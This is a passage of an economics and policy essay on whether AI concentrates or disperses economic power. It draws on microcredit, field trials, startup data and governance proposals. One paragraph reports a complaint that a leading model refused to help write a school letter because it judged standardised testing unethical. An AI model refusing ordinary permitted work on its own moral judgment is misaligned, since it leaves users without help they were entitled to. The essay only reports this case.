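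Pricing is the most obvious means of capture. Google and Meta can offer AI free at scale because they control both the models and the products people use, according to Caribou's *Is compute the new airtime*. Software firms such as Slack and Notion typically pay a model supplier by the token. A supplier that also sells a competing product can raise these firms' costs while keeping its own product free. *To Unleash AI Innovation, Stop Model Providers from Picking the Winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) therefore argues that control of the underlying infrastructure will decide whether large companies or new entrepreneurs build the next applications.

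Suppliers also set the terms of use. Axios' *Zuckerberg* reports that Meta can train its systems on nearly every conversation people have with its AI, although the company recently added a private mode. A supplier's choices about how a model behaves can also affect users. Zuckerberg complains in his essay that one leading model refused to help write a letter to prospective parents at a school on the grounds that standardised testing is unethical. Finally, a supplier can withdraw the service, or a government can force it to, as happened to Anthropic's customers in June 2026.

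Zuckerberg's remedy is personal agents that share their users' goals. Trajano and Luyt, writing for the Lowy Institute, reply that distributing AI through Meta could make both individuals more capable and Meta more powerful. They recall that in 2015 Zuckerberg defended subsidised Facebook access in developing countries as a way to support social and economic rights. In their view, Facebook gained most, because it expanded into new markets.

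### How far open weights reduce dependence

A customer who can run an open model has an alternative, which limits what a closed supplier can charge:

highest price = cost of using the open model + value of the closed model's advantage + cost of switching

Suppose AI is worth $10,000 a month to a small firm. An open model would cost the firm $2,000 a month to run, the closed model's better quality is worth another $1,500, and switching would cost $1,000 a month when spread over a year. The closed model's supplier can therefore charge up to $4,500 before the firm has a reason to leave. Without the open model or another competitor, it could charge almost $10,000.

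Open weights therefore reduce a supplier's power over price most when a second-best model is good enough and the customer can switch easily. Customers also have to know about an alternative and understand its cost before it puts pressure on prices, as the Mexican experiment illustrates.

Open weights protect customers better against changes in terms and sudden cut-offs, because a developer cannot take back a published model. But customers still depend on the developer for the next version, as Meta's record shows. In August 2026 Zuckerberg said the company would "resume releasing some open source models", beginning with Muse Glimmer and then a version of Muse Spark 1.2. These releases increase access, but Meta decides how long they continue.

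### Influence over the rules

Lenders have spent heavily to influence regulation. In *A Fistful of Dollars* (2012), Igan, Mishra and Tressel found that US lenders who lobbied on mortgage rules before the 2008 financial crisis made riskier loans than other lenders and had worse results during it. This fits the idea that lobbying protected risky lending, but it does not prove that lobbying changed the rules. Lenders also sometimes lose, as when Andhra Pradesh shut down a large microcredit industry in 2010 despite the companies' objections.

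SB 1047, a California bill of 2024, would have required safety protocols, outside audits and incident reports for the most advanced AI models, and protected whistleblowers. It also proposed CalCompute, a public computing service for start-ups, researchers and community groups. OpenAI opposed the bill and, according to Salvaggio, lobbied Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it, which he did. In a 2026 policy paper, OpenAI called for audits, incident reporting and wider access to AI. Salvaggio thinks the company now promotes ideas it helped defeat when they were about to become law.

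OpenAI's stated reason was different. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote in August 2024 that the federal government should regulate the most advanced AI, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. Salvaggio allows that OpenAI may have objected to state regulation or to the bill's details rather than to its general goals. Newsom raised a separate objection in his veto message, that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. OpenAI's lobbying is well documented, but it is harder to know whether the lobbying decided the outcome. A year later Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which included incident reporting, whistleblower protection and plans for CalCompute, but not mandatory outside audits.

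Anthropic has tried to shape federal law as well. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and model evaluators would not need a licence. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

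Meta has publicly asked for faster construction of data centres, fewer restrictions on training data and no policy that delays American models by even a month. Zuckerberg presents these as ways to keep the United States ahead of China and to prevent centralisation. They would also reduce Meta's costs, so legislators need a way to judge his argument independently of the company.

In Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming 'Tokenocracy' Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026), Frazier warns that only people with tokens and chips can do the research that holds AI companies accountable. OpenAI has offered up to $100,000 in funding and $1 million in credits for research that develops its policy ideas, according to Salvaggio. Such research could be sound, but researchers who rely on a company for both money and models may hesitate to criticise it.

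### When elite capture costs little

Elite capture can occur without doing much damage. Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues surveyed 3,998 households in 400 Indonesian villages for *Does Elite Capture Matter* (2019). Official village leaders and their relatives were 8 percentage points more likely than equally well-off households to receive free health insurance meant for the poor, 5 points more likely to receive cash and 3 points more likely to receive subsidised rice. Informal leaders, such as teachers and religious figures, and their relatives were about 6 points less likely to benefit than others.

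The researchers also ran an experiment with a programme that gave larger payments to fewer households. In some villages central officials chose the recipients with a poverty test, and in others a village meeting chose them. Leaders and their families had no advantage under either method, even when only leaders were invited to the meeting. One likely reason is that a village leader can pass as middle-income more easily than as one of the poorest people in the village.

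A simple calculation shows why favouritism cost so little in the health insurance programme, where it was greatest. Leaders and their relatives made up at most 15 percent of the population, 42 percent of households received the insurance, and the leaders' families were only 9 percent richer than others:

0.15 × (0.08 / 0.42) × 0.09 ≈ 0.003

Under favouritism, the people who received benefits were on average about 0.3 percent richer than those who would have received them under a fair system. Alatas and colleagues estimate that ending favouritism across the four programmes would raise the programmes' benefit to society by about 0.5 percent. Better information about who was poor could raise it by more than 20 times as much. They warn that governments may lose more by excluding capable local leaders than by tolerating some favouritism.

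This is good evidence against assuming that capture ruins every public programme, but two of its conditions may not hold for AI. First, the elite in these villages was hardly richer than everyone else. If leaders' families had been ten times as rich as others, the last number in the calculation would be 9 instead of 0.09, and the result would be about 26 percent. Second, a family can use only so much subsidised rice or health insurance, whereas a company can keep buying compute. Unlike an auction without limits, a fixed allowance for each person, such as Frazier's "token floor", would restrict how much an elite could take, because an official's relatives could not collect thousands of allowances.

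### Evidence that would reveal capture

Vera-Cossio and Cole found favouritism by comparing similar borrowers, lenders and years. Researchers could do much the same for AI if they had the data.

| Form of capture | Evidence that would show it | Evidence as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair allocation | When compute runs short, providers cut free users' quotas but protect their largest customers | Press reports and commentary, with little data on who uses how much |
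| Provider power | Prices rise faster than costs for customers who would find it hard to leave | Cases of cut-offs and costly migrations, but no clear measure of excess profit from dependence |
| Influence over rules | Lawmakers drop measures that would restrain developers because of lobbying, and not for other reasons | Documented lobbying, with an uncertain effect on the results |

Researchers comparing prices would have to account for quality, since a customer may pay more because the model has improved. The equivalent of Vera-Cossio's test would compare the terms the same customer gets from several providers. To study lobbying, researchers could compare successive drafts of a bill with companies' private proposals. Politico's publication of the Anthropic bill now makes this possible in one case.

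## Whether AI supplies what poor users lack

AI could help people without business experience more than a small loan could, because it can provide some of the skill and advice that a loan doesn't. But some of its other differences from a loan are less helpful to the poor.

Someone who uses a free chatbot owes nothing, so she does not face the early repayments that kept borrowers in Kolkata from investing their whole loan. An AI company can also serve people whom no bank would accept, because it pays only for the extra computing, whereas a lender needs capital for every loan and loses money when borrowers default.

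However, because AI is cheap to copy, competitors can use it too. If ten food stalls on a street all use AI to cut waste, they may undercut each other until most of the gain goes to their customers. Unlike a 10,000-rupee loan, which will buy no more next year than it does now, AI will become more capable, but the larger shop across the road will have the better AI too.

The most hopeful difference is that AI may teach people what Hyderabad's new business owners seem to have lacked, such as what to sell and how to price it. But it does not provide land, cash, customers or legal standing. A chatbot can tell a woman who sews by hand which machine to buy, but she still needs thousands of rupees to buy it. It can draft a family's claim to a plot of land, but the registry has to accept the claim. A loan is more useful in this respect because the borrower can spend it on whatever she lacks.

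### The Kenyan trial of an AI business adviser

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), Otis, Clarke and colleagues tested AI advice on 640 small business owners in Kenya. They recruited the owners through Facebook advertisements in 2023 and surveyed them three times before assigning them to groups by lottery. The businesses included fast-food stands, poultry farms and internet cafes. The median owner was 26, had a college degree and had run the business for a year. Monthly profits ranged from about $15 at the 5th percentile to about $340 at the 95th.

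Half the owners got free, unlimited use of a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp. The researchers instructed it to tailor its advice to Kenyan small businesses, for example by suggesting an informal savings group instead of venture capital. It answered each question with three to five practical suggestions. The other half got a business training guide, so that both groups received some help and had equal reason to report good results. The guide was close to a placebo, since only one owner mentioned it when describing changes to the business.

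The researchers then surveyed both groups four times over two months and combined revenue and profit into one index. They found no average gain. Their highest estimate was 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.16. Low take-up cannot explain this result, as it might for microcredit, because 275 of the 322 owners offered the assistant used it.

The average combined opposite effects. According to the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, owners who had been performing below the median did nearly 10 percent worse with the assistant, while those above it may have done over 15 percent better. If a weak business earned 100 and a strong one 300, these effects would change their earnings to 90 and 345, raising the ratio between them from 3 to 3.8. The loss is more certain than the gain,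 because in the 2024 version the confidence interval for weaker businesses lay entirely below zero, while the interval for stronger businesses just included it.

Stronger and weaker owners asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. Among weaker owners without the assistant, 39 percent mentioned discounts or advertising when describing recent changes. The assistant raised that share by about 12 percentage points. Such changes can reduce profits. For example, an owner who charges 100 shillings for something that cost her 80 has to sell twice as much after a 10 percent price cut to earn the same profit. Stronger owners more often chose changes that suited their own business, such as finding another source of power for blackouts or renting out gaming accessories in an internet cafe. The researchers planned the comparison of strong and weak businesses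 in advance but looked for the reasons afterwards, so the explanation is less certain than the difference between the groups.

As in Hyderabad, people who were already doing well seem to have gained most, but in Kenya the others also lost. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the researchers' article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, suggests that an assistant with access to an owner's accounts and competitor information could filter out advice that does not fit. The 2023 assistant had only what owners typed into it. A current agent that can read the accounts might avoid some of the harm, so the trial is poor evidence of what AI would do for the same owners today. It does show that free advice can hurt people who have no good way to judge it.

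### Why weaker workers gain in workplace trials

Most studies of AI at work have found that it helps weaker performers most. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) found that less experienced and less skilled customer support workers gained most. Otis and colleagues list several other experiments with the same result, on tasks such as writing press releases and consulting memos.

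The type of task can explain much of the difference. A support worker has to answer the customer on the line, and an AI draft is often good enough to send, whereas a business owner has to decide which problem to work on and which of two dozen suggestions to try. The support worker's employer has already found the customers, paid for the equipment and chosen the task, so the worker can benefit from AI without having to provide any of these. Many of the trials simplify work further. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) warns that controlled, artificial settings often lack realism.

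Even if AI narrows the gap in output between workers, the employer may also keep the extra revenue. Suppose a call centre earns $10 per call. A novice handles 20 calls a day for $150, and a veteran handles 30 for $220. With AI, the novice handles 26 and the veteran still handles 30, so daily revenue rises from $500 to $560. If total wages stay at $370, the employer's margin grows from $130 to $190 and the workers' share of revenue falls from 74 to 66 percent.

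The novice could ask for a raise, but any other novice with the same tool could do the job just as well. The veteran's position may get worse, because a novice now does 87 percent as much work as the veteran for 68 percent of the pay. If rival call centres use the same AI and cut their prices, customers will get some of the profit. A study of calls per worker would not measure any of these effects.

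Evidence on independent sellers bears more directly on the question of power. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports field experiments in online retail and finds limited evidence that AI's percentage effect on sales differed between small and large sellers. If both groups' sales grew by the same percentage, their market shares would stay the same.

### More code without more downloads

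AI agents have advanced furthest in software, so it should be among the first fields to show whether they can replace other assets. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who started using AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier.

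Developers who used autocomplete, agents that work alongside them and agents that work alone made 180 percent more commits (saved sets of changes), but they worked on only 50 percent more projects and published only 30 percent more releases. This was not a randomised trial, and developers may adopt a tool just as they get busier. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues looked at developers who took up two tools without AI. One tool had no lasting effect, and the other raised activity by about 23 percent, far less than AI coding agents did.

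They explain the shrinking gains by the human work that each stage still needs, such as reviewing code before publishing it. In a simplified version of their model, every quantity equals 1 before AI:

output of a stage = [0.75 × (output of previous stage)⁻³ + 0.25 × (human effort)⁻³]^(−1/3)

If one stage doubles its output and human effort stays the same, the next stage's output rises by 43 percent. Even an unlimited supply of code could raise the next stage's output by only 59 percent. The table shows the results of applying the formula repeatedly to autocomplete, which helps only with writing code.

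| Stage | Measured increase | Increase from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | starting point |
| Files changed | 51% | 54% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% |
| Changes proposed for review | 11% | 19% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 13% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% |

Demirer and colleagues chose the formula's two parameters to match these results, so the close fit is not independent proof. The fit does put software near the case in which output depends on whichever is scarcer, the tool or the other assets. Agents have begun to change this. Those that work alongside developers raised releases by 20 percent, twice as much as autocomplete. They also affected the middle stages much more than the formula predicts, probably because they do some of the work in those stages. Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between code written and software published to narrow as agents take over more stages.

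Finding users is a separate problem. About 100,000 new iPhone apps came out in April 2026, up from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on the Apple, Google or Chrome stores. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from about 79 to 86 percent.

Even with those percentages, the number of modestly successful apps could grow. If 50,000 new apps a month became 100,000, the number with at least ten ratings would rise from 10,500 to 14,000. But total use of new apps did not rise, so there is no sign that they took users from established ones. The extra apps may be worse, or people may have too little time to discover them, and Demirer and colleagues cannot tell which. They had barely a year of data on agents and did not cover software that companies buy or build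 for themselves.

Some of the growth in coding activity may also have causes other than AI. *So where are all the AI apps?* (2026) found that software packages created after ChatGPT's release had 13 updates in their first year, compared with 6 for packages from 2014. But the figure had already reached 10 in 2019, before modern AI coding tools existed.

### Who starts new firms with AI

The best evidence for the hopeful view comes from new businesses. *Prompted to Start* (Bena, Bian and Giannetti, 2026) compared US industries whose tasks people often do with AI to those whose tasks they seldom do with it. After ChatGPT's release, startup formation rose by 20 percent more in the first group. More of the new firms opened in places with little venture capital and few specialised workers. They were smaller than earlier startups, but there were so many of them that employment in new firms rose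 by 7 percent and average earnings by 5 percent.

Founders in these industries also emphasized technical skills more and fundraising less when describing themselves, which suggests that AI reduced their need for investors. But they were hardly poor or desperate, since they tended to come from growing companies and had earned about as much as other founders before they left. AI seems to have replaced capital for people who already had professional skills.

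The pattern in China is similar. *AI as "Co-founder"* found that first-time founders drove the rise in small firms there, and that the new firms had fewer shareholders. But the rise was concentrated in regions where more people already had skills relevant to AI.

Starting a business is also easier than reaching the top of a market. *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (Kim, Kang and Song, 2026) analysed 160,143 launches on Product Hunt, a website where users vote on new digital products. Launches rose by 40 percent between 2022 and 2023, and by 2025 solo launches had grown nearly 90 percent more than team launches. But teams' share of the daily top ten rose from 50 to 53 percent, and the largest teams gained most.

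Kim, Kang and Song think teams still have an advantage in experience and judgment. Teams may also rank higher because five founders have more friends and colleagues who will vote for their product. That would make the rankings a worse measure of quality, but contacts are also an asset that AI does not supply. About 97 percent of solo products had no update within a year, up from 95 percent before ChatGPT, so many of the new founders were probably trying out an idea.

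These studies count firms, jobs and launches. They do not measure whether large companies lost market share.

### Where people use AI

AI cannot supply missing skills to people who do not use it. Microsoft uses data from its own products, adjusted for differences between countries, to estimate the share of working-age people who used generative AI. The table combines Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026) and *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026) with second-quarter figures from a Chinese news report, IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The Global North is roughly the world's richer countries.

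| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes the gap in use between richer and poorer countries as widening, and in percentage points it is. But the ratio has hardly changed, because use is growing at about the same rate in both groups.

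Differences in the amount of use are much larger. In 2025 Anthropic found that Claude use in Singapore was 4.6 times what the country's working-age population would predict, while use in Nigeria was 0.2 times the predicted amount, a 23-fold difference per person. In its next report, Anthropic found that income per person still explained much of the variation between countries, although use was becoming more even across US states. These figures cover only Claude, so they may exaggerate differences in overall AI use.

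Use is also unequal within poorer countries. In an IMF working paper, Fan and Nguyen (2026) used Anthropic's data to estimate how much labour cost AI saves in different occupations. In developing economies, nearly all the savings came from a small group of professional jobs. Kenyans and Indians in those jobs may well be catching up with their counterparts abroad while moving further ahead of other workers at home.

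There is some evidence that programmers in other countries are catching up with those in the United States. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, estimated that AI wrote 29 percent of new Python functions in the United States, but that the country's lead was shrinking. Newer users' lack of experience may slow this process. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that people who have used Claude for longer get better results, which could widen existing inequalities. But people who get poor results may stop using Claude, in which case practice would explain only part of the difference.

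### What current agents can replace

Koning, one of the researchers on the Kenyan trial, later helped run an experiment with newer AI. *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) covers 515 high-growth startups, all of which received access to frontier models, usage credits and technical training, according to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. A randomly chosen group also received case studies of how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. The rest attended workshops on general business practice.

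The startups that received the case studies found 44 percent more uses for AI than the others, were 18 percent more likely to gain paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. They wanted 39.5 percent less outside investment but just as much labour. Since every startup had the same AI, the difference came from knowing where to use it. That knowledge was a complementary asset, but one that costs little to share.

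As in microcredit, the gains were concentrated at the top. They were largest at or above the 90th percentile of revenue, so the typical startup may have gained much less than the headline figure.

Students also seem to benefit from help with using AI well. *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (Globerson, Choudhury et al., 2026) compares students on summer business courses who were given simulated AI colleagues to practise with and students who were given standard AI tools. The first group wrote significantly better business plans. The researchers call the findings preliminary, and most of them work for Google, which developed the system.

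Current agents therefore let a founder with professional skills do without some of the programmers and investors she would once have needed. Customers are still hard to find, and may be harder to reach now that so many new products compete for their attention. There is no comparable evidence that agents have replaced land, cash or legal standing for anyone.

Much less is known about poor people's businesses, because the relevant trials are recent or still running. *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson, 2026) describes a trial of an AI mentor that helps business owners in Kampala understand their customers. *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty* (Chamberlin, Gebrekidan and Oyinbo, 2026) describes a planned test of whether 1,680 maize-growing households in Nigeria make better decisions when AI explains how uncertain the returns on fertiliser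 are. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* describes a trial in 600 Kenyan villages that will measure farmers' yields and income. A similar trial in 317 Ethiopian villages runs until the end of 2027, according to *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia*.

Until these trials have results, user satisfaction is weak evidence that AI tools raise incomes. Farmers liked the AI services in *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026), but 30 percent of those surveyed had a university degree or similar qualification, far more than is typical, and the effects on yields had not yet been tested.

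Two of the new projects combine AI with something else that users may lack. In Tanzania, researchers are offering small business owners AI advice to help them get and use digital loans, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Leveraging Voice-Based Digital Learning and Generative AI*. In Kenya, J-PAL's *LLM-Powered Digital Advisory Services for Agripreneurs and Smallholders* describes a pilot that gives farmers AI advice and a digital service for coordinating with local agricultural businesses. The full trial will add a group that gets only the advice, to measure its value without the coordination service.

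## What this implies for AI governance

Free access helps people who could not otherwise afford AI, but different policies are better suited to other causes of power concentration. The table lists seven kinds of policy and the weakness each one addresses.

| Policy | Weakness it addresses | Example from 2025 or 2026 | Backers | Cost or scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free or subsidised access | Some people cannot afford useful AI | South Korea's "AI for All" | South Korean government | 52 million citizens; cost uncertain |
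| Access with capital, training and market entry | Users lack other things they need to profit from AI | Small-business programmes and regional AI hubs | OpenAI | No budget yet |
| Public compute and research commons | Independent researchers cannot afford frontier work | CalCompute; an open research commons | California; Konwinski and other scientists | Billions of dollars for one new frontier model |
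| Open weights, portability and competition law | Customers cannot easily leave, and rivals cannot reach them | EU orders to Meta and Google; EU cloud rules | European Commission | Fines of up to 10% of turnover |
| Public shares in AI firms | Few people own the companies that profit | American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act | Senator Bernie Sanders; OpenAI and the White House favour other versions | About $7 trillion in shares |
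| Collective bargaining over data | One writer or user has no leverage over a developer | Joint bodies that license data | Vincent, Prewitt and Li | Proposal only |
| Limits and oversight | A few people control the strongest models | State safety laws and federal testing | Several US states; OpenAI | The most advanced models |

### Access and what people need with it

Free AI already reaches a broad public. OpenAI (2026) reports in its policy agenda that as many women as men use its tools and more of its users earn under $100,000 than over. There is much less evidence that free access improves anyone's relative position. In the Kenyan trial, the free assistant did not raise average business results, and it made weaker businesses do worse.

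OpenAI's April policy paper put access to AI on a par with literacy or electricity, according to The Decoder. Salvaggio objects that the paper asks governments to subsidise the industry's product in the name of underserved communities. Salvaggio adds that it also asks them to build energy infrastructure for AI faster, although data centres burden those communities most directly. A subsidy is less likely to entrench one company if people can spend it with any provider, as Frazier proposes. South Korea gets some of the same protection by using three consortia.

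OpenAI also supports programmes that give small businesses AI tools, technical support and hands-on training, along with regional hubs that connect employers, unions and colleges. These efforts fit the evidence better than access alone does. Startups gained from case studies on using AI, and poor households gained from livestock combined with training and income support.

But OpenAI's list leaves out capital and customers, which poor business owners often lack. The projects in Tanzania and Kenya that combine AI advice with loans or links to local businesses come closer to providing everything these owners need, though this kind of support costs far more per person than a chatbot account.

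### Public compute and a research commons

At a meeting called Open Frontier, Konwinski and other scientists resolved to build a research commons. He wants public investment, philanthropy and contributions from companies to pay for it. California's planned CalCompute is a more modest version.

The best objection to a publicly funded commons is its cost. It could not match the largest developers' budgets, and much of the public money would go to the companies that already dominate chip supply. A commons might still be valuable for research that doesn't require the largest models. For *Alternatives to Concentrated AI* (2026), the Decentralization Research Center interviewed 36 people and collected nearly thirty working systems, institutions and standards. It found working alternatives everywhere except in chip manufacturing and frontier model training. These examples show that alternatives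 are possible, but not that many people use them or that large companies have lost market share.

### Competition law and portability

In October 2025 Meta banned rival general-purpose AI assistants from WhatsApp's business service. It readmitted them in March 2026 for a fee. In June the European Commission ordered Meta to restore free access while it investigates. This was only the second interim order the Commission had issued in a competition case since it gained the power in 2004, according to Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point*. Meta called the order "regulatory overreach" and said it would appeal. The ban fits poorly with Zuckerberg's hope that people's agents will keep each other in check, because it left Meta AI as the only general-purpose assistant on WhatsApp.

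In July the European Commission told Google to give rival assistants equal access to Android, which 60 percent of EU users have on their devices. Users will be able to call up a rival assistant by voice and have it book a taxi in another app. From January 2027 Google must also share anonymised search data with competitors, including chatbots that offer search, according to the Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026).

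Google warns that these changes could expose sensitive data and system functions to outsiders, according to TechCentral.ie's *EU forces Google to open up Android and its search engine*. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) instead argues that the Commission left Google too much control. Google, or a body it approves, will certify rival assistants before they can use five features, including acting inside other apps. These are among the features rivals need most, and Google can suspend a rival's access to them. Some screening is reasonable for software that can read a person's messages and spend their money, but an independent body would have less reason than Google to keep competitors out.

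The European Commission extended the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law for the largest digital platforms, to cloud computing on 8 December 2026, when it designated Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure as "gatekeepers". They have six months to comply with rules that make it easier to move data and switch between software services (Kirkwood, 2026, *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*). The Commission found that the two companies' proprietary technical features make it hard for businesses to leave (European Commission, *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*). Many firms wanted the law to cover AI more directly, but after a review in April the Commission chose to concentrate on enforcing the existing rules (Kirkwood, 2026, *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes*).

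Most of these measures are too new to have measurable results. The best sign that they could work comes from Britain. According to Slaughter and May's *Digital Markets Act*, the threat of a similar designation there led Amazon and Microsoft to cut the fees they charge customers for moving data out of their clouds. Regulators may also need to watch for takeovers. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that dominant firms could absorb their rivals after a crash unless regulators act first.

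Open weights also let customers leave a closed provider. But *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) points out that open models may not disperse power if closed ones stay ahead, or if only people with capital can profit from the open ones.

### Public shares in AI companies

The richest tenth of Americans own 93 percent of shares, according to Gardels, so most people would gain little as owners if AI companies became much more valuable. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in June 2026 that would transfer half the stock of large AI companies to a public fund. His office says the fund would hold about $7 trillion at current valuations and pay out 5 percent a year, or more than $1,000 per person (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*).

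The idea has support well beyond the left. *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (Schena, 2026) reports that about seven in ten Americans in a June survey favoured such a transfer. President Trump has proposed that the government take stakes in AI companies, although the White House has not said how large. His commerce secretary reportedly supports a public fund, while his treasury secretary would put the shares towards "Trump Accounts". Sanders' bill had no official cosponsors when he introduced it, according to Fortune (2026).

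OpenAI's version would invest in AI companies and in other firms that use AI, and could distribute the returns directly to citizens. Altman has separately suggested that large companies pay 2.5 percent of their market value each year in shares. If a company issued new shares to make these payments and the fund never sold any, the fund would own half the company after about 28 years, whereas Sanders would transfer half at once.

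Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) notes that the Sanders bill does not explain where the money for the annual 5 percent payment would come from, and that the fund could not sell its shares. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion. If that money came from dividends and the fund owned half of each company, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year in total. Axios also notes that the bill covers data centres and robotics as well as AI models, and that it could reduce the value of ordinary people's pension investments.

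The fund's votes matter more for the concentration of power than its payments do. Seven commissioners would use the votes attached to its shares to block decisions they considered harmful. The president would nominate the commissioners from a bipartisan list provided by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. This would give the public a check on company executives, but it could also give one political party influence over every major AI developer. The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* argues that government in the boardroom would create perverse incentives. For example, a government that relies on AI profits loses money whenever it restrains the companies. Shares without votes would avoid giving the state this control but would leave the people who now control the companies in charge.

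Alaska has the best-known working example of a public fund that pays residents. The fund has saved oil revenue since 1976 and is now worth $91 billion. Residents received more than $3,200 each in 2022 and will get $1,200 for 2026. This is good evidence that a government can share income from a valuable resource for decades, but not that a fund can govern the companies it owns.

### Bargaining over data

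Developers need text, images and other information that millions of people produce, but hardly any of them can negotiate alone. Suppose a developer earns $1 billion from a model trained on the archives of 100 newspapers. Losing one archive would cost the developer $1 million, because the other 99 contain much of the same information, but losing all 100 would cost it $400 million. The newspapers could get at most $100 million in total if they negotiated separately, but could demand up to $400 million if they negotiated together.

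Vincent and colleagues want journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users to form groups that negotiate over pay, permitted uses and reporting. In the United States, competing businesses that set terms together may break antitrust law, so Vincent and colleagues ask regulators to create explicit exemptions ("safe harbours") for these groups.

A bargaining group would lose much of its leverage if developers could copy the same information from elsewhere or train on another model's output. High licence fees could also strengthen the richest developers, because start-ups and universities might be unable to pay them. Bargaining groups could reduce this problem by charging small developers less. The proposal rests mainly on economic theory and early research on sharing data, so nobody yet knows how much bargaining power these groups would gain.

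### Oversight of the strongest models

None of the policies above would necessarily reveal what a developer's most capable system can do, or stop its owners from misusing it. OpenAI supports safety laws and bills in California, New York and Illinois that emphasise public reporting on catastrophic risks, whistleblower protection and penalties for developers that neglect safety. It also wants Congress to require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to test the most capable models. If Congress creates a full federal system, OpenAI wants federal law to override state laws on the same risks.

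The most direct objection comes from Doctorow (2026), who argues in *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products* that the large US companies talk about danger because they want protection from competition, including from China. The companies do have this incentive, but the danger may still be real. Lawmakers can limit the risk of protecting incumbents by applying costly requirements only to the most capable models and leaving smaller developers free to compete. They can also keep safety rules separate from rules against training rival models.

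These laws could expose dangerous concentrations of capability, but there is little evidence so far on whether they change who holds power. Courts and legislatures would also need to see the results of federal tests.

### Wide release and misuse

Wider release spreads the benefits of AI but gives more people the chance to misuse it. The right balance depends on how much harm one person could do, whether others could repair it, and how much ordinary users lose if they have to wait for access.

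The case for releasing AI tutors widely is strong. Students may use them to cheat, and the tutors may teach them something false, but schools can respond to both problems. A tutor also doesn't have to be the best in the world to be useful. Governments can subsidise AI tutors, and developers can publish the model weights, without much danger.

A coding agent is harder to judge because the same skill helps people repair software and break into it. OpenAI supports "trusted access" to AI tools for cyber defence, which would give defenders a head start. But small companies also need coding agents to compete. A delay of two months, like the one before Anthropic released Fable 5, probably does them little harm. A permanent restriction would leave approved companies with better tools than everyone else.

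A model that could help someone make a biological weapon needs much tighter limits on access. Suppose ten million people can use it, one in a million tries to make a pathogen, and each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success. Ten people would try, with about a 10 percent chance that at least one succeeds. If only 1,000 researchers had access and were no more trustworthy than anyone else, the chance would be about 1 in 100,000. Few shopkeepers or programmers need this capability, so withholding it from the public would do little to concentrate economic power.

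One general-purpose model may be able to tutor, help with advanced hacking, and assist with dangerous biology. A company that runs the model as a service can offer tutoring to everyone, check who is asking for advanced hacking help, and refuse dangerous biology requests. Publishing the weights gives up much of this control. A developer therefore has to base the decision to publish on the model's most dangerous ability, even if most people would use it as a tutor.

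### How to test a policy's effect on concentration

An ordinary trial can make an access policy look good even if the policy only moves sales from one business to another. Suppose 100 shops in a town share a fixed total of 1,000 sales, 10 each. Five shops, chosen by lottery, get an AI tool, and their sales rise to 14 each. Together they now sell 70, leaving 930 for the other 95 shops, or about 9.8 each. A trial comparing the two groups would show a gain of about 4.2 sales per shop, although total sales have not changed.

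To see what happens as more shops get the tool, suppose it makes a shop about 1.43 times as attractive to customers, which matches the figures for five shops.

| Shops with the tool | Sales of each shop with it | Sales of each shop without it | Gain a trial would report | Total sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10.0 | – | 1,000 |
| 5 | 14.0 | 9.8 | 4.2 | 1,000 |
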